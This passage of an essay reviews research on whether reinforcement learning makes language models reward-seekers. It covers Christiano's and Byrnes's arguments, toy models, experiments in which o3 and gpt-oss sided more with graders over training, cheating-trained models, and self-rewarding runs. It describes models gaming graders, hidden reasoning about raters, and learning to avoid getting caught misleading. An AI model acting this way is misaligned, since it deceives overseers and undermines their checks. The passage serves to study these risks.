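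A better objection is that a model can exploit a flawed grader without thinking about it. The model in the example might get into the habit of leaving out caveats, and then reasoning about the rater would no longer earn extra reward. If the habit closes a 10-point gap after 300 updates, reward-directed reasoning stops growing at about 2% of decisions. Christiano's argument therefore holds only if gaps last, either because new tasks keep creating them or because habits are slow to form.

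Chance also matters when a kind of reasoning is rare. Zhong's run used 64 answers for each update, so if reward-directed answers started at a 0.1% share, about 94% of updates would at first contain none. A few unlucky grades early on could delay the growth shown in the table for a long time. An agent might also avoid situations in which reward and task diverge, as Byrnes avoids cigarettes.

Some evidence supports the basic rule that training strengthens whatever correlates with reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports an experiment that trained a model on grade-school math problems and tracked patterns in its internal activity. Patterns strengthened if they initially correlated with right answers and weakened if they correlated with wrong ones. But they changed by different amounts, and they leveled off early while accuracy kept improving. Real traits may therefore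 not gain a constant amount with every update, unlike the traits in the log-odds example.

More direct evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5, which Højmark and colleagues summarize. The model's unspoken reasoning about graders grew over training. When researchers suppressed its representation of the grader, its training reward fell, as we would expect if thinking about the grader increases reward, which Christiano's argument requires. The tests don't show how much this thinking would still help once the model had time to learn habits that earn reward without it.

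### Fitting the reward too closely or too loosely

*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes a similar pressure in an imagined AI that learns the way Byrnes, who wrote it, thinks the brain does. He separates learning about the world from learning what to want. Hearing that Kampala is the capital of Uganda gives someone new knowledge but doesn't change their desires, whereas trying a new activity and enjoying it gives them a new desire. As this second kind of learning continues, the AI's desires match its reward function more and more closely, including the function's mistakes. If approval from people is part of the reward, for example, the AI may come to favor forcing people to approve.

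One remedy is to stop updating the AI's desires before they fit the mistakes. Byrnes doubts that stopping all updates at a fixed time would work, because the model may learn the wrong desire first, and stopping early would then preserve it. For example, a model might learn "don't get caught being misleading" before "don't be misleading", since getting caught has an immediate, visible effect on the other person.

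Desires that fit the reward too loosely cause different problems. An AI might want "human flourishing" and then have to decide whether some unfamiliar technology counts. Byrnes thinks a person handles such cases by checking how they feel, which an AI without human social instincts can't do. One commenter disagreed, pointing out that Claude already reasons about fairly unfamiliar cases with moral intuitions it got from its training.

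With loose fitting, chance also plays a larger role in what the AI ends up wanting. In an extreme example, Zhong had a model reward itself from 0 to 9 after each answer, with no instructions about what deserved a high number. Zhong ran this sixty times from the same starting model, with the same prompts in the same order. Some of the resulting models claimed to have feelings, one called itself the Guardian Angel of China, and another said its own work deserved full marks. Zhong calls it a toy project, and an ordinary grader would have kept the runs much closer together. But it shows that a few hundred updates can change a model a great deal without determining what it becomes.

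People may avoid fitting their reward too closely because the brain updates some desires only in certain situations. Byrnes imagines a supernatural being offering his spouse a small bubble tea in exchange for destroying a planet of happy aliens. He would refuse, even though nobody would ever find out. He suggests that people learn compassion when others are physically present, and that the brain stops adjusting it when nobody is there. A person who gets away with harming someone far away therefore doesn't gradually unlearn compassion. Training doesn't pause in this way for a network whose reward depends only on visible behavior, so it strengthens each violation that goes undetected.

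If Byrnes is right, experience may shape most of what people want quite tightly while leaving a few important desires unchanged, so it is misleading to say that experience shapes people only loosely. But the brain circuit behind this explanation is still speculative. The same commenter objected that people lived alongside slaves for most of history and saw their suffering every day without much compassion. That is a serious problem for any theory that another person's presence is enough to teach compassion, and it suggests that culture strongly influences whom people care about.

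### Do varied tasks favor reward-seeking?

*Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to ask when reward-seeking reasoning would win out. In each training environment, the AI either reasons about reward or relies on a local skill, meaning whatever it has learned about doing well there without thinking about reward:

expected reward = p × (reward when it reasons about reward) + (1 − p) × (reward from local skill)

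In a single environment, reward-seeking can beat the local skill if it starts out more successful and the skill doesn't catch up too quickly. It can also win if the two start out equally successful and reward-seeking improves faster. Christiano's argument depends on this same competition between reasoning and habit.

Adding environments can favor a general ability to work out what a grader rewards over skills specific to one environment. Suppose training consists of 100,000 updates. With one environment, a local skill gets practice from all 100,000. If the updates are spread evenly over 1,000 environments, each local skill gets only 100, because learning to format a spreadsheet doesn't help with a chemistry problem. The ability to work out what a grader rewards still gets 100,000 if it carries over completely between environments. Habits would still eventually close the gaps, but they would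 take much longer.

In the model's simulations, reward-seeking grew with the number of environments as long as it started out more successful on average and carried over at least as well as local skills did. The rarer it was at the start, the more environments it took for reward-seeking to become dominant. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplied the number of environments needed by about the same factor.

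Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly suggests that training may favor widely useful patterns of thought because it reinforces them in more circumstances. In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduced Trait Selection Decomposition in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. It is a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the team checked it against several models and training methods. Researchers could use such measurements to test arguments like Redwood's, which have so far been mostly qualitative.

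The great variety of human life may not turn people into reward-seekers because thinking about the brain's reward signal rarely helps anyone get more of it. Someone choosing between dinner with a friend and an evening alone will do about as well by asking which they would enjoy as by asking which would produce more reward. In training, a model that predicts what its grader checks for may do noticeably better than one that doesn't. If this explanation is right, the fact that people don't become reward-seekers is weak evidence about models trained with graders they can predict.

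The toy model has serious limitations, many of which *Physics of RL* acknowledges. It sorts every answer into one of two types and assumes that getting better at the task directly doesn't help a model that is reasoning about reward. One commenter pointed out that arithmetic also works across many environments and has nothing to do with reward. The same is true of checking one's work. Training on varied environments should favor all general skills, and it favors reward-seeking over careful work on the task only if reward-seeking earns more reward. The post suggests testing the toy model by giving small language models known skill gaps and then training them on different numbers of environments.

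### What happened as o3's training went on

Højmark and colleagues tested whether reward-seeking actually grows during training. Their promise-breaking experiment compared two snapshots of o3, but most of their evidence concerns harmless coding habits, such as whether a program uses single or double quotation marks. They again trained two copies of the model on invented documents with opposite preferences, this time setting the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or European Union law. For quotation marks, the measure is:

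gap = log-odds of double quotes when the grader prefers them − log-odds of double quotes when the grader prefers single quotes

A positive gap means that the model sided with the grader.

Every set of documents needed two authorities with opposing preferences because attempts with only one had failed. A model given documents about one authority's preference tended to infer that the others shared it. For example, one version trained to please OpenAI's leadership was given documents saying that European law required a certain coding style, and it inferred that the leadership supported the law.

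The researchers also checked their method on models whose aims they knew. They trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short coding tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trying to please.

Across 14 coding tests, o3's average gap in favor of the grader generally grew during reinforcement learning. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap stayed flat or changed relatively little. If o3 had only become better at acting on what it read, it should have become more responsive to every authority. The trend was stronger in some tests than others, and the run included no safety training, so a released model might behave differently.

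Coding habits shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points in the unmodified gpt-oss-120b and 86 points in versions that had learned to cheat on tests. Højmark and colleagues had not trained the cheating versions themselves, so they are less likely to have tuned their method to get this result. The difference suggests that training a model to exploit one kind of grader can make it more responsive to graders in general. The coding habits were unrelated to cheating, so the models had learned more than a few specific tricks.

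These results support Christiano's expectation better than any human evidence does. But o3 got both more updates and more practice at predicting graders over the run, and the study doesn't show which of these caused the change.

The trend may not be universal, either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. This was one person's course project, and Olmo 3's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce the effect. The result is still evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't always make a language model more reward-seeking.

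### People and models in the same game

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compares people and models more directly. In its game, a player repeatedly chooses one of six potions and tries to brew it by selecting ingredients in the right order. Some potions need two ingredients and others need four. Players learn only whether each attempt worked. After a short practice, they get 144 turns to try whichever potions they like, then a surprise test on all six. The 175 human players got no extra pay or course credit for learning recipes, so a player who wanted only to see attempts succeed could find one easy recipe and repeat it.

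Most people gradually learned different recipes and often cycled through them for practice. They got 40% of their attempts right during the free turns and 64% of the familiar recipes right on the test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B had more successes than people during the free turns, but their performance dropped sharply on the test. They favored easy potions and tended to repeat the one they had just made. Molinaro and colleagues call this reward hacking, because the models kept getting positive feedback by exploiting a solution they already knew.

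That label is too strong if it suggests reward-seeking in Turner's sense. The models brewed the potions correctly, so they never took a reward without doing the task, and the message that a potion had worked wasn't the reward used to train them. The models may have understood the game as a request to succeed as often as possible, a reasonable reading of a task with right and wrong answers. The people may also have been pursuing reward, since many people enjoy learning something new.

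The other models' results make it harder to blame reinforcement learning. Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated potions and chose easy ones about as often as people did, though it spread its choices less evenly across the six. It also scored nearly perfectly on the test of familiar recipes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly throughout, although it learned much better when the researchers replaced potions with acrobatic moves. Asking models to reason step by step reduced the drop in GPT-5's and Qwen's test scores, but asking them to act like human participants made little difference.

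People also differed from one another much more than repeated runs of the same model did. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, similarly said in the podcast discussion with Millidge that models reuse the same themes and character names in stories after reinforcement learning. Some of this difference between people and models would exist whatever the training method, because every run of a model starts from the same parameters, while each person's habits come from a different life. Testing one model on the potion game before and after reinforcement learning would show how much that training contributes.
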